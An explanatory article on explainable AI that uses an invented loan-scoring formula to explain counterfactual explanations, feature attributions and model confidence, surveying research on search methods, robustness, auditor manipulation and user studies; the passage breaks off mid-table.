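# What explanations of model outputs convey: counterfactual changes, causes and confidence

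## What an explanation can tell a user besides the output

An explanation of a model's output is information that helps a person understand why the model produced that output, or what to make of it. The model might be a credit scorer that turns down a loan application, a clinical program that flags a patient as high risk, or a language model that answers a question in prose. Research on such explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. It goes back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) date the surge of interest to 2017, after deep neural networks and other opaque models had spread.

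A *model* here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes an input and returns an *output*, such as a decision, a number or text. Each item of the input that the model uses, such as income or age, is a *feature*. When the output is one of two decisions, the *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one to the other.

What counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability in terms of the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a particular audience. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes explanation as an interaction, because it depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do. For example, a table of weights may explain a refusal to the bank's analyst but not to the applicant.

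### A loan model and one refusal

A small invented loan model makes these terms concrete. It uses three features: income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in the job. It combines them into a score:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.3 × years in the job − 3

The bank grants the loan if the score is at least 0. The decision boundary is therefore every combination of the three features that makes the score exactly 0, which is a flat plane if one draws the features as three axes. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability of repayment:

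probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 corresponds to a 0.5 probability of repayment, so the bank lends to anyone whose predicted probability is at least 0.5.

For an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, the score is 3.0 − 2.0 + 0.6 − 3 = −1.4. The probability of repayment is about 0.20, so the bank refuses the loan.

Real credit-scoring models can have this form. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression, which produces such formulas, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Anyone who has the formula can analyze the refusal by hand, but the applicant doesn't have it and might struggle to use it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class logistic regression as transparent, meaning that a person can understand the model as it stands,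 but add that a non-expert audience may need a separate explanation.

### Three questions that the refusal leaves open

Lipton has a comparison for the bare output. A doctoral student asks her adviser where to submit a paper, and the adviser names one conference. The advice may be good, but she has no way to combine it with what she knows herself. The refused applicant is in much the same position, and does not know what would have changed the decision, what caused it, or how far anyone should rely on it. One sentence in answer to each might run as follows:

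- *What would change it?* "With an income of 44,000 euros instead of 30,000, the model would have granted the loan." This is a *counterfactual explanation*: it states a changed input for which the model would have given a different output.
- *What caused it?* "The debt of 10,000 euros lowered the score by 2 points, compared with no debt." This comes from an *attribution*, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output.
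- *How far to rely on it?* "The model puts the probability that this applicant would not repay at about 0.80." This is the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives that its output is correct.

Without the formula, a user cannot derive one of these sentences from another. An applicant who learns that debt lowered the score by 2 points cannot tell whether paying off half of it would have been enough, because the sentence doesn't give the score's distance from the boundary. Neither the counterfactual nor the attribution indicates whether the model predicts well, since a model with worthless weights would produce equally precise statements. The 0.80 is relevant to that question, but it is the model's own figure and has to be checked against what borrowers later do.

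For a formula this short, an attribution is weight times value, so income adds 3.0, debt subtracts 2.0, and the two years in the job add 0.6. A large neural network has no such weights to read off, so other methods have to estimate the attributions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes two popular ones. LIME makes small random changes to the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them, whose weights serve as the attribution. SHAP treats the features as members of a team and divides credit among them using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

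Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, offer some evidence that users ask about counterfactual changes, causes and confidence. They drew up a bank of typical user questions from the technical literature, then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users want to know. Three of their nine categories concern changes to the input: how it would have to change to get a different result, how much it could change and still get the same one, and what would happen under a particular change. They add that answers to such questions let users understand a model's decision boundaries. The categories "why" and "why not" ask for reasons, "performance" asks how well the model does, and the other three concern the model's general logic, its training data and the use of its output. An older list by Lim and Dey, drawn from users' questions about context-aware software, has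 certainty as a separate type. Because Liao and colleagues interviewed designers rather than users, their bank is better evidence that users ask such questions than of how often they ask them.

Whether an explanation should include confidence depends partly on how "explanation" is defined. Liao and Varshney distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which covers only the model's internal process, from a broad sense that also covers training data, performance and uncertainty, and they argue that users need the broad one. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) criticizes the existing literature for covering only features, training examples and counterfactuals. In its example, a mortgage approver who can see which applicants the model is uncertain about knows when to step in.

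The three questions don't cover fairness. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) opens with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know why, what could be changed, and whether the decision was fair. An attribution can provide evidence about fairness, for example by showing that the model penalises a short time in the job. Judging whether that penalty is fair requires a standard from outside the model.

### Causality, confidence and trust as goals

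We can also sort explanations by purpose. Lipton found that papers on interpretability gave diverse and sometimes conflicting motives, which he grouped into five categories: trust, causality, transferability (whether a model still works in new conditions), informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues extended the list to nine goals and assigned each a main audience. Four of these goals are directly relevant to the applicant's questions.

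| Goal | Lipton | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Main audience in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, trustworthiness | Several meanings, from expecting good performance to being willing to hand over control | Assurance that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected users |
| Causality | Hypotheses about the natural world | Causal links among the variables in the data | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
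| Informativeness | Useful information for a human decision-maker beyond the output | Information about the problem and the model's inner relations | Everyone |
| Confidence | No separate goal; comes up under trust | Robustness and stability of the model | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |

The survey also classifies works by goal, with more than a hundred under informativeness, 15 under confidence, nine under trustworthiness and only seven under causality.

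Both works use "causes" to mean causes in the world that the data describe, which explains why that last number looks odd given how often people ask for the cause of a decision. Lipton's example is a regression that reveals a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. The association suggests a hypothesis that scientists must then test, since an unobserved factor could cause both. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that a machine-learning model finds correlations and can at best give a first intuition of what causes what.

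The applicant is asking what caused the model's output, and for the loan model the causes are known with certainty. Two more years in the job would raise the score by 0.6 because the formula adds 0.3 per year. The formula doesn't show whether staying longer in a job makes borrowers more likely to repay. Perhaps steady habits lead people both to keep their jobs and to pay their debts. Zhong's caution that an account of association "is not automatically a causal account" applies to reading the weight of 0.3 as advice on how to become a better borrower.

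Trust and confidence are harder to distinguish. Lipton points out that if trust were only the expectation that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy without any explanation. He suggests that people also care about *which* cases a model gets right. They might safely leave decisions to a model that errs only where people also err, but would want to supervise one that fails on cases people find easy. An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish those models, but a confidence figure for each case might. The everyday sense of confidence is more useful here than the survey's, which is stability, roughly that the model does not behave erratically. The 0.80 attached to one refusal is confidence in the everyday sense, because it describes that particular refusal.

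Lists of this sort have kept growing, and *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that some items on them depend on others. Trust and accountability, for example, rest on more basic properties such as faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what actually determined the output. The paper acknowledges that this ordering comes from a reading of the literature and has not been tested empirically. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, because if the sentence about debt misdescribes the model, any trust the applicant bases on it is misplaced.

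### What an applicant, a clinician and a developer need

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) group the people who want explanations by their knowledge and goals. Developers know the technology but not the field of application, and want to find and fix faults in the model. Doctors and bankers who use its outputs know the field but not the technology, and have a decision to make. Patients and customers usually know little about either, and want to understand the decision, contest it, or find grounds to trust it.

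A developer of the loan model would have little interest in a single refusal. They would find it more useful to know whether 0.3 per year in the job works for all kinds of applicant, or whether the errors cluster among people who have just started work. Dhar and colleagues therefore match developers with methods that describe a model's behaviour across many inputs or reveal its internal mechanism, and match the people affected with counterfactuals.

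The applicant needs a change they can make. In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked 32 laypeople to choose among forms of explanation in four settings, including buying a house and checking their risk of diabetes. When participants wanted to improve their own predicted outcome, they looked for features they could control. By that standard, the sentence about an income of 44,000 euros is of little use to someone who can't expect a raise. When participants wanted to decide how much to trust the system, they asked about its performance as well as the important features. So affected people do want to know how reliable a model is, although the survey's table doesn't list them as an audience for information about confidence.

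The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians want explanations. Those interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) repeatedly asked for the features behind a result, and also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 9 of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if it came with its rationale, especially if the recommendation was unfamiliar. But most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One said that in practice they wanted "to know less" because they were already overwhelmed.

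These findings conflict less than they seem to. Clinicians who have a guarantee of accuracy already know how far to rely on the output, so they can do without the causes. The need for explanation also depends on how difficult the task is. A nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be mistaken for another lung disease. These small interview studies report what clinicians say they want, not whether they make better decisions when they get it.

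### Reading one answer as another

Readers may be tempted to draw advice from an attribution. In the loan model, a higher income is one of the changes that would have secured the loan. But income also has the largest positive contribution, 3.0 points, so an applicant who sees the three numbers may well conclude that income was not the problem.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied errors of this kind. They trained a small neural network on home-equity credit data, presented it to nine interviewees as a system that decides on higher credit-card limits, and showed them three explanations of individual decisions: an attribution, a counterfactual, and a curve of how one person's score changes as a single feature varies. The interviewees generally interpreted the contents of an explanation correctly. When they needed information it did not contain, they often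 made a plausible assumption without noticing, for instance by taking the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

Showing users the missing explanation, in a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first explains why the explanation users are viewing cannot support their conclusion, then offers one that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 participants, who worked with attributions or curves, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise what an explanation leaves out.

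## Counterfactual explanations: which input changes would alter the decision

The refused applicant would have received the loan with an income of 44,000 euros, with 7,000 euros less debt, or with a mix of smaller changes. All of these are true counterfactual explanations, so a method that produces them has to select which to report.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) set out the standard form of these explanations: the model returned its output because certain features had certain values, and it would have returned a different output if those features had taken other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. If f is the model and x the input, a counterfactual is an input x' with f(x') ≠ f(x). *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) adds the usual conditions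 that x' must be close to x and should preferably differ from it in only a few features.

A counterfactual explanation, like the weights of the loan formula, describes the model and not the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to the belief of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn.

The change given by a counterfactual is also sufficient to alter the decision, but it may not be necessary. Earning 14,000 euros more would secure the loan, but the applicant could also secure it without any increase in income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) formally analyses existing methods and places nearly all of them in one family, which yields sufficient reasons.

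### Searching for the nearest change

When a computer trains a model, it holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output is the desired one, by minimising

λ × (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here y' is the output the person wants, and the squared term measures how far the output for the candidate x' is from y'. The second term, d, is the distance between the candidate and the person's actual data. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d. The computer solves the problem for one λ, then raises λ and repeats this until the output is close enough to y'.

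For d they suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by that feature's typical spread:

d(x, x') = sum over features k of |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k

The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) of a feature is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. For five applicants with incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90, the median is 30, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60, and the MAD is 10. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 25, mostly because of the one high earner. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD puts euros and years on a common scale, and makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person.

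To see the effect of λ in the loan model, let f be the score, y' be 0, and the MAD of income be 10. If λ is below about 0.36, the best candidate is the applicant's present income, because any raise increases the distance more than it reduces the weighted error. At λ = 1 the best income is 39,000 euros, but the score there is −0.5 and the bank still refuses. At λ = 10 it is 43,500, and at λ = 100 it is 43,950. As λ grows, the solutions approach 44,000 from below, so a program that uses this objective needs either a tolerance or a target slightly beyond the boundary.

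### How the distance picks the explanation

The score has to rise by 1.4 points. The table lists four ways to raise it by exactly that much and gives their distances, assuming a typical spread of 10 in income and 3 in years. The columns differ only in the spread of debt.

| Change | Distance if debt has a spread of 4 | Distance if debt has a spread of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Income +14 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
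| Debt −7 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| Years in the job +4.67 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Income +4 and debt −5 | 1.65 | 1.03 |

The bank tells the applicant to earn more with the smaller spread and to pay off debt with the larger one. The formula and the applicant are the same in both cases, and only the other people in the bank's records differ.

The solution also depends on how the distance is calculated. In the first column, one unit of distance raises the score by 1.0 point through income, 0.9 through years in the job and 0.8 through debt. Because the distance adds up absolute changes, the solution with the smallest distance changes only income. If the bank squared the scaled changes before adding them, large changes would increase the distance disproportionately, and the solution would involve all three inputs: 5,700 euros more income, 1,800 euros less debt and a year and a half longer in the job. An applicant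 would find that harder to follow than a change in income alone.

Wachter and colleagues found the same on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, and searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change earlier grades, because grades span a smaller numerical range than exam scores. For two of the five students they report, it produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With absolute changes divided by the MAD, it did not change earlier grades and gave short answers, such as an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0.

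### Adversarial examples, attributions and principal reasons

Computer security researchers use the same search to find *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. One well-known method, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, which Wachter and colleagues describe as a counterfactual by another name. Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in their purpose and in how they measure distance. Attack methods tend to make tiny changes to many pixels so that nobody notices them, and they often produce images that a camera couldn't have taken. An applicant needs a change they can see, in a few features, that leads to a situation a real person could be in.

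An attribution doesn't show how far an applicant is from the decision boundary, so removing the feature that counts most against them may not change the decision. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 20, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, giving a score of −2.4. Debt is the only feature that lowers their score, but clearing all of it would raise the score only to −0.4, still below the boundary. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) make this point in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, and add that the simple formula LIME fits can misdescribe the model. A counterfactual gives the model's actual output for a particular input, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the changed values.

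Lenders in the United States have long given *principal reasons*, a short list of the factors that counted most against an applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these with counterfactuals. Official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who just passed. Suppose that people who just pass average an income of 33, a debt of 6 and 3 years in the job. The refused applicant is 0.3 points behind them on income, 0.3 on years and 0.8 on debt. The principal reason is therefore debt, but the nearest counterfactual, with a debt spread of 4, changes income.

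According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are meant to justify a decision by naming what the lender held against the applicant, while counterfactuals are meant to show the applicant how to get a different decision. Principal reasons can also be much vaguer. A lender may cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

### Sparsity, plausibility, actionability and diversity

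A counterfactual that is valid and near can still be useless, so researchers have added further requirements. One is *sparsity*, which means that few features change. It is measured by counting the features for which x'_k differs from x_k. Because this count changes in whole-number steps, a gradual search can't easily minimise it. Wachter and colleagues get sparse answers indirectly, by using absolute values in their distance function, and Mothilal and colleagues simplify each counterfactual after the search.

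*Plausibility* means that the changed input resembles real cases. The crudest safeguard is to keep every feature within the range of the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did when they explained predictions of diabetes risk. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, use a finer measure, the *local outlier factor*. With a single neighbour it is

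distance from x' to a / distance from a to its own nearest neighbour

where a is the nearest real person with a good outcome, and a's neighbour is another such person. A value above 1 marks x' as an outlier. If the nearest approved borrower is 0.35 units from the counterfactual and 0.5 from the next approved borrower, the factor is 0.7 and the counterfactual sits comfortably among real cases.

*Actionability* means that the person can make the change. This is usually enforced by limiting the search, for example to l_k ≤ x'_k ≤ u_k for each feature k. If an applicant cannot earn more than 36,000 euros and cannot wait for years to pass, the nearest change within both limits (with a debt spread of 4) is an income of 36,000 euros and a debt of 6,000.

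Limits rule out impossible changes, but all other changes are still treated as equally easy once they are scaled by each feature's spread. A personal distance multiplies each feature's change by a weight w_k for how hard that person finds it. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 crowd-workers pairs of loan counterfactuals in which the ordinary distance favoured one option and a distance with weights set by the researchers favoured the other. Participants chose the option favoured by the ordinary distance in 63.81% of cases, so the fixed weights predicted their choices less well than no weights. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, a preference the researchers' weights did not reflect.

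*Diversity* means offering several counterfactuals that differ from one another, so that the person can choose. Mothilal and colleagues built a widely used method for this called DiCE. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k at once by minimising

average yloss(f(c_i), y) + λ₁ × average dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first term is a *hinge loss* that penalises candidates that don't get the desired decision y. In the loan model it is max(0, 1 − score), which falls to zero once the score reaches 1, a repayment probability of 0.73. A squared error would keep pushing the candidate towards a probability of 1, which would make the changes needlessly large. The second term is a distance like the one above, except that DiCE averages over features and counts a change in a category, such as type of employment, as 1.

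The third term rewards diversity, measured by det(K), the determinant of a table K whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j)). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their shared entry. The DiCE distance between the raise of 14,000 euros and the debt reduction of 7,000 is 1.05, so their entry is 0.49 and the diversity is 0.76. Replacing the debt reduction with an income of 43,000 euros and a debt of 9,500, which is almost the same advice as the raise, lowers the diversity to 0.13.

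Mothilal and colleagues tested whether such a set also conveys where the decision boundary runs. They assigned each input near the original the decision of the closest example in the set, and this rule was about as accurate as LIME, which is designed to approximate the boundary. But DiCE does not always find valid counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of its counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but as few as 68% were valid in some settings on hospital triage data.

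Text needs different measures for the same properties. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model rewrite a text until a separate classifier changes its label. They measure validity as the share of texts whose label flips, nearness as the similarity of the two texts' numerical representations, and plausibility as how well another language model predicts the wording. On news articles, one earlier method that asks a language model for a minimal edit kept a similarity of 0.86 but flipped only 16% of labels. Their method, which returns failed attempts to the model with feedback, flipped 97.5%, but with much larger edits that lowered the similarity to 0.47.

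### Equally near changes and features nobody can change

Sometimes several changes are equally near, so distance alone can't determine which one to report. If the typical spread of income were 9 instead of 10, a raise of 14,000 euros would be as near as a further 4.67 years in the job, and so would every mixture of the two. Which one the applicant hears about would depend on where the search started. Wachter and colleagues start the search at several random points and offer the different solutions as a set. This works for the applicant as long as the lender shows the whole set, but a lender that shows only one solution can pick the one that suits it.

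Counterfactuals can also involve changes that nobody can make. In the law school data, the counterfactuals for Black students included becoming white. This is absurd as advice, but the counterfactual is valuable because it shows that the prediction depends on race. Removing race from the search would give every student usable advice but hide that dependence.

Suppose a bank's formula deducted 1.4 points from applicants born abroad, and one such applicant would otherwise have scored exactly 0. If the search for counterfactuals covered only changeable features, the explanation would be that the applicant needed to earn 14,000 euros more. This is true, but it leads the applicant to believe that the bank refused them because of their income. Barocas and colleagues warn of this effect, and Wachter and colleagues concede that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence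 that the attribute was irrelevant. An auditor therefore needs an unrestricted search, even when the restricted one is more useful to the applicant.

### When the bank retrains the model

Changing one's income or debt takes time, and banks update their models. An applicant who reaches exactly 44,000 euros has no margin, so if the bank has meanwhile changed the constant in the formula from −3 to −3.3, the score is −0.3 and the bank refuses again.

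Research on *robust* counterfactuals tries to include the margin. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the common definition of a robust counterfactual as the nearest x' that has at least probability p of being accepted by a model drawn at random from a set of possible later models. Suppose the constant is equally likely to become −2.8, −3 or −3.3. An income of 44,000 euros then has a two-in-three chance of being accepted. For p = 0.95, the applicant needs 47,000 euros, which increases the distance from 1.4 to 1.7.

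The result depends on which later models the set contains. *ElliCE* (2026) uses the *Rashomon set*, all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. It approximates this set by an ellipsoid and uses a formula to find the least favourable prediction of any model inside, so it can guarantee that a counterfactual holds for all of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys other approaches, some of which guarantee a whole region of inputs. Such a region also suits explanations that give a lower and an upper bound for each feature, for example an income between 47,000 and 55,000 euros. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) study explanations of this kind in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*.

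A guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid when the model changes covers only the kinds of change it assumes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared methods under several kinds of change. With one method, between 94.1% and 100% of counterfactuals remained valid after the small, bounded parameter changes it was designed for. Across all kinds of change, the figure fell to 58.5% on a breast cancer dataset and 83.5% on a diabetes dataset, but stayed at about 95% on the other two. Another method's counterfactuals nearly always remained valid after retraining, but its guarantee did not cover retraining, and a bank that retrained its model differently could have invalidated many of them.

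Robustness also imposes a burden, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* objects that it falls entirely on the applicant. In the example, they have to earn another 3,000 euros to protect themselves against a decision the bank makes. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed putting the burden on the bank instead. The law would treat a counterfactual as a promise, and anyone who made the stated change would get the loan whatever the current model predicted. The bank would then sometimes lend to people it now considers bad risks, such as the applicant at 44,000 euros, whose repayment probability is 0.43 under the new formula. That seems tolerable if promises expire after a year or so, but harder to defend if a recession has changed who repays.

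### Models built to mislead an auditor

Regulators and researchers also use counterfactuals to check for discrimination, by comparing how much the inputs of refused people in different groups would have to change to get a favourable decision. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender can defeat this check.

Slack and colleagues exploited the way most methods search for counterfactuals. The search starts at the applicant's own data and changes it in small steps that lower the objective. When the model is a neural network, the objective can have several low points, and where the search starts affects which one it reaches. Slack and colleagues trained networks together with δ, a small fixed change to the input. From anyone's real data, the search ends at a distant low point, so the groups look equally treated. If the lender first adds δ to the data of the favoured group, the search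 ends at a much nearer one. In their illustration, δ amounts to changing a man's age by half a year.

One test used data on violent crime in American communities. For communities predicted to be at high risk, the method of Wachter and colleagues found that the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.68 where most residents were Black and 35.31 elsewhere, which an auditor would accept as equal. With δ, the distance for the other communities fell by a factor of 20, to 1.76. This was the largest drop. The factor was between 1.8 and 4.5 for three other search methods on the same data and for all four methods on German credit data. The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than an unmanipulated one, so their accuracy would hardly have revealed the manipulation.

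Starting the search from slightly randomised data reduced the factor to 1.2, but the network in that test was only 75% accurate. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also helped. The attack requires the lender to know the auditor's method, which Slack and colleagues consider realistic because agencies often publish their tests. They tried the attack only on neural networks. It could not work on the loan formula, because the objective there has no separate local minima and the search reaches the same minimum distance from every starting point.

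### What the advice takes for granted

Even an honest lender with a stable model must make assumptions to offer a counterfactual as advice. Barocas and colleagues identify four such assumptions, and some replies to them are stronger than others.

Counterfactual methods assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" might mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding a new job, and a new job would also reset the years in the job to zero. Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating features as independent. They reply that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to laypeople, and that people can use counterfactuals to spot errors in their own data without one. This reply works for spotting errors, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

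The methods also assume that the training data can be used to compare changes in different features. A year in the job might be equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's records and 10,000 in a competitor's, and neither figure reflects how hard it is for the applicant to get a raise or wait a year. The loan table has the same problem. The natural remedy is to weight the changes differently for each person. Choudhury and colleagues predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy by combining such weights with limits on how much change each person would accept. But Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state all the constraints that matter to them, and a lender would have to collect this information from every applicant.

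A further assumption is that the decision can be treated separately from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone planning to change jobs for better health insurance should not abandon the plan because a bank's letter mentions length of employment. Leaving out length of employment can also do harm, since an applicant told only about income and debt has no reason to think that changing jobs matters. A diverse set of counterfactuals eases this conflict, because applicants can weigh the options against plans the bank doesn't know about. The bank would have to intrude on applicants' privacy if it tried to respect their autonomy by finding out about those plans itself.

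The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds in one direction to each feature, and has only two outcomes. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would pass the favoured range. Engineers can prevent this by constraining the model during training, and the loan formula already responds in one direction to each feature. A bank that also sets interest rates has more than two outcomes. If it grants its best rate at a score of 1 or higher, the applicant needs an income of 54,000 euros for that rate and might never learn this from a letter that mentions 44,000. The objective of Wachter and colleagues can handle this case, since y' can be any output. Somebody still has to choose y', however, and Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

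Several of these remedies require the bank to show more counterfactuals, which it may want to avoid because each counterfactual at the decision boundary reveals a point on that boundary. The three single-feature changes for the refused applicant give three points on a plane, and anyone who knows that the formula is linear can use them to work out exactly whom the bank accepts. Larger models take more points to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about trade secrets or about applicants gaming the model to limit what people can explore.

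They propose that lenders who give such explanations should have a duty to act in the applicant's interest, as lawyers do towards clients. They argue that lenders should at least disclose how they generate the explanations. For the loan, that would include the typical spreads, because the spread of debt determines whether the lender tells the applicant to earn more or to owe less.

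## How counterfactuals are shown to people and what they learn from them

The bank can tell the refused applicant about the income of 44,000 euros in a sentence, in a table, through on-screen controls, or as part of a range. These forms differ in how much of the decision boundary they show.

### Sentence, table, sliders and range

Counterfactuals are usually shown to people as a sentence, such as "If your income had been 44,000 euros, the bank would have granted the loan." This gives one input that would have been accepted. An applicant refused at 30,000 euros can infer that the boundary lies somewhere between the two incomes, but not whether 42,000 would have been enough. Some counterfactuals omit the number and give only a direction. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) gives the example "if you had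 asked for a lower amount".

A table sets the applicant's data beside the changed data and highlights the difference:

| | Your application | An application the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | **44,000** |
| Debt | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 2 |

The table shows the same accepted input as the sentence. It also shows that the model uses debt and years in the job and that both stay the same, which an applicant would not learn from the sentence alone.

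Sliders let the applicant change each feature and see whether the decision changes. With a debt of 10,000 euros, the decision switches at an income of 44,000. If the applicant lowers the debt to 8,000, it switches at 40,000. From these two observations they can work out that 1,000 euros of debt counts as much as 2,000 euros of income, which neither the sentence nor the table shows. How much they learn depends on which combinations they try.

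A range covers many inputs at once, as in "With debt and job unchanged, any income of 44,000 euros or more would have been enough." The applicant learns where the decision switches as income rises, and that it doesn't switch back at some higher income. Ranges over several features are harder to read. For example, the bank could say it accepts any income from 44,000 to 54,000 euros, combined with any debt from 5,000 to 10,000 euros and at least 2 years in the job. Every combination in this box passes, since even the worst one scores exactly 0. But the box leaves out an income of 40,000 with a debt of 8,000, which also scores 0. Because the box's sides run parallel to the axes while the decision boundary is slanted, it can't show that less debt makes up for a lower income.

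Applicants who receive a single counterfactual may wrongly infer how the model would decide in other circumstances. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that advises an applicant to raise her account balance to 14,000 dollars. She assumes that this will still be enough when she is two years older, but under the bank's model it won't be. The paper proposes adding a card with an interpretation that holds for the model. For the loan model, the card could state that a higher income never hurts an application.

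### Liking, deciding and predicting

Few researchers have tested any of these forms on people. Choudhury and colleagues cite a review in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included a user evaluation, and 7% used one to compare methods. Existing experiments measure different things, often under the same name, "understanding".

Some studies ask people whether they find an explanation clear, plausible or satisfying. Others test whether it helps people make better decisions, for example whether a loan officer who sees counterfactuals gets better at judging who will repay. Still others test whether people can predict the model's output, for example whether it would approve a loan for an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 8,000. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. An applicant may find a letter clear and satisfying but still wrongly predict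 the model's decision on next year's figures. A loan officer who can predict the model perfectly will repeat its errors if she always follows its decisions.

### Single points against ranges

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared single-point counterfactuals with ranges. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to approve or reject loans based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and its term. Each of 252 online participants played a rejected applicant, saw either single points or ranges, presented as numbers, text or a graphic, and then answered twelve questions about how to change the outcome.

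People who saw ranges answered more accurately, rated their own understanding higher and gave more confident answers, and all three differences were significant. The format (numbers, text or a graphic) affected how long people took but had no significant effect on their understanding. People who felt they understood the system also tended to answer correctly. This matters because an applicant who is confident but wrong may spend months on a change that doesn't get them the loan.

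The advantage probably comes partly from the extra information in a range. Someone who knows that incomes from 44,000 to 54,000 euros pass can tell that 50,000 passes, whereas someone who knows only that 44,000 passes has to guess. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it didn't measure how much either form adds to seeing the decision alone.

Röber and colleagues had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model, and randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, feature importance scores (SHAP attributions), point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The study therefore compares different people, although the paper calls it a within-subjects design, which would mean that everyone tried every condition. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000 euros. Each interval covered a tenth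 of the feature's full range.

In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. In the next 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. In the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves, and smaller errors improved their chances of winning a £50 gift card. The table compares each group with the participants who saw no explanation. Errors are in standardised units, and a negative number means smaller errors.

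| Explanation | Error in estimating the true price, first block | Predicting the model | Choosing the model, all features visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 (p = 0.163) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 (p = 0.079) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
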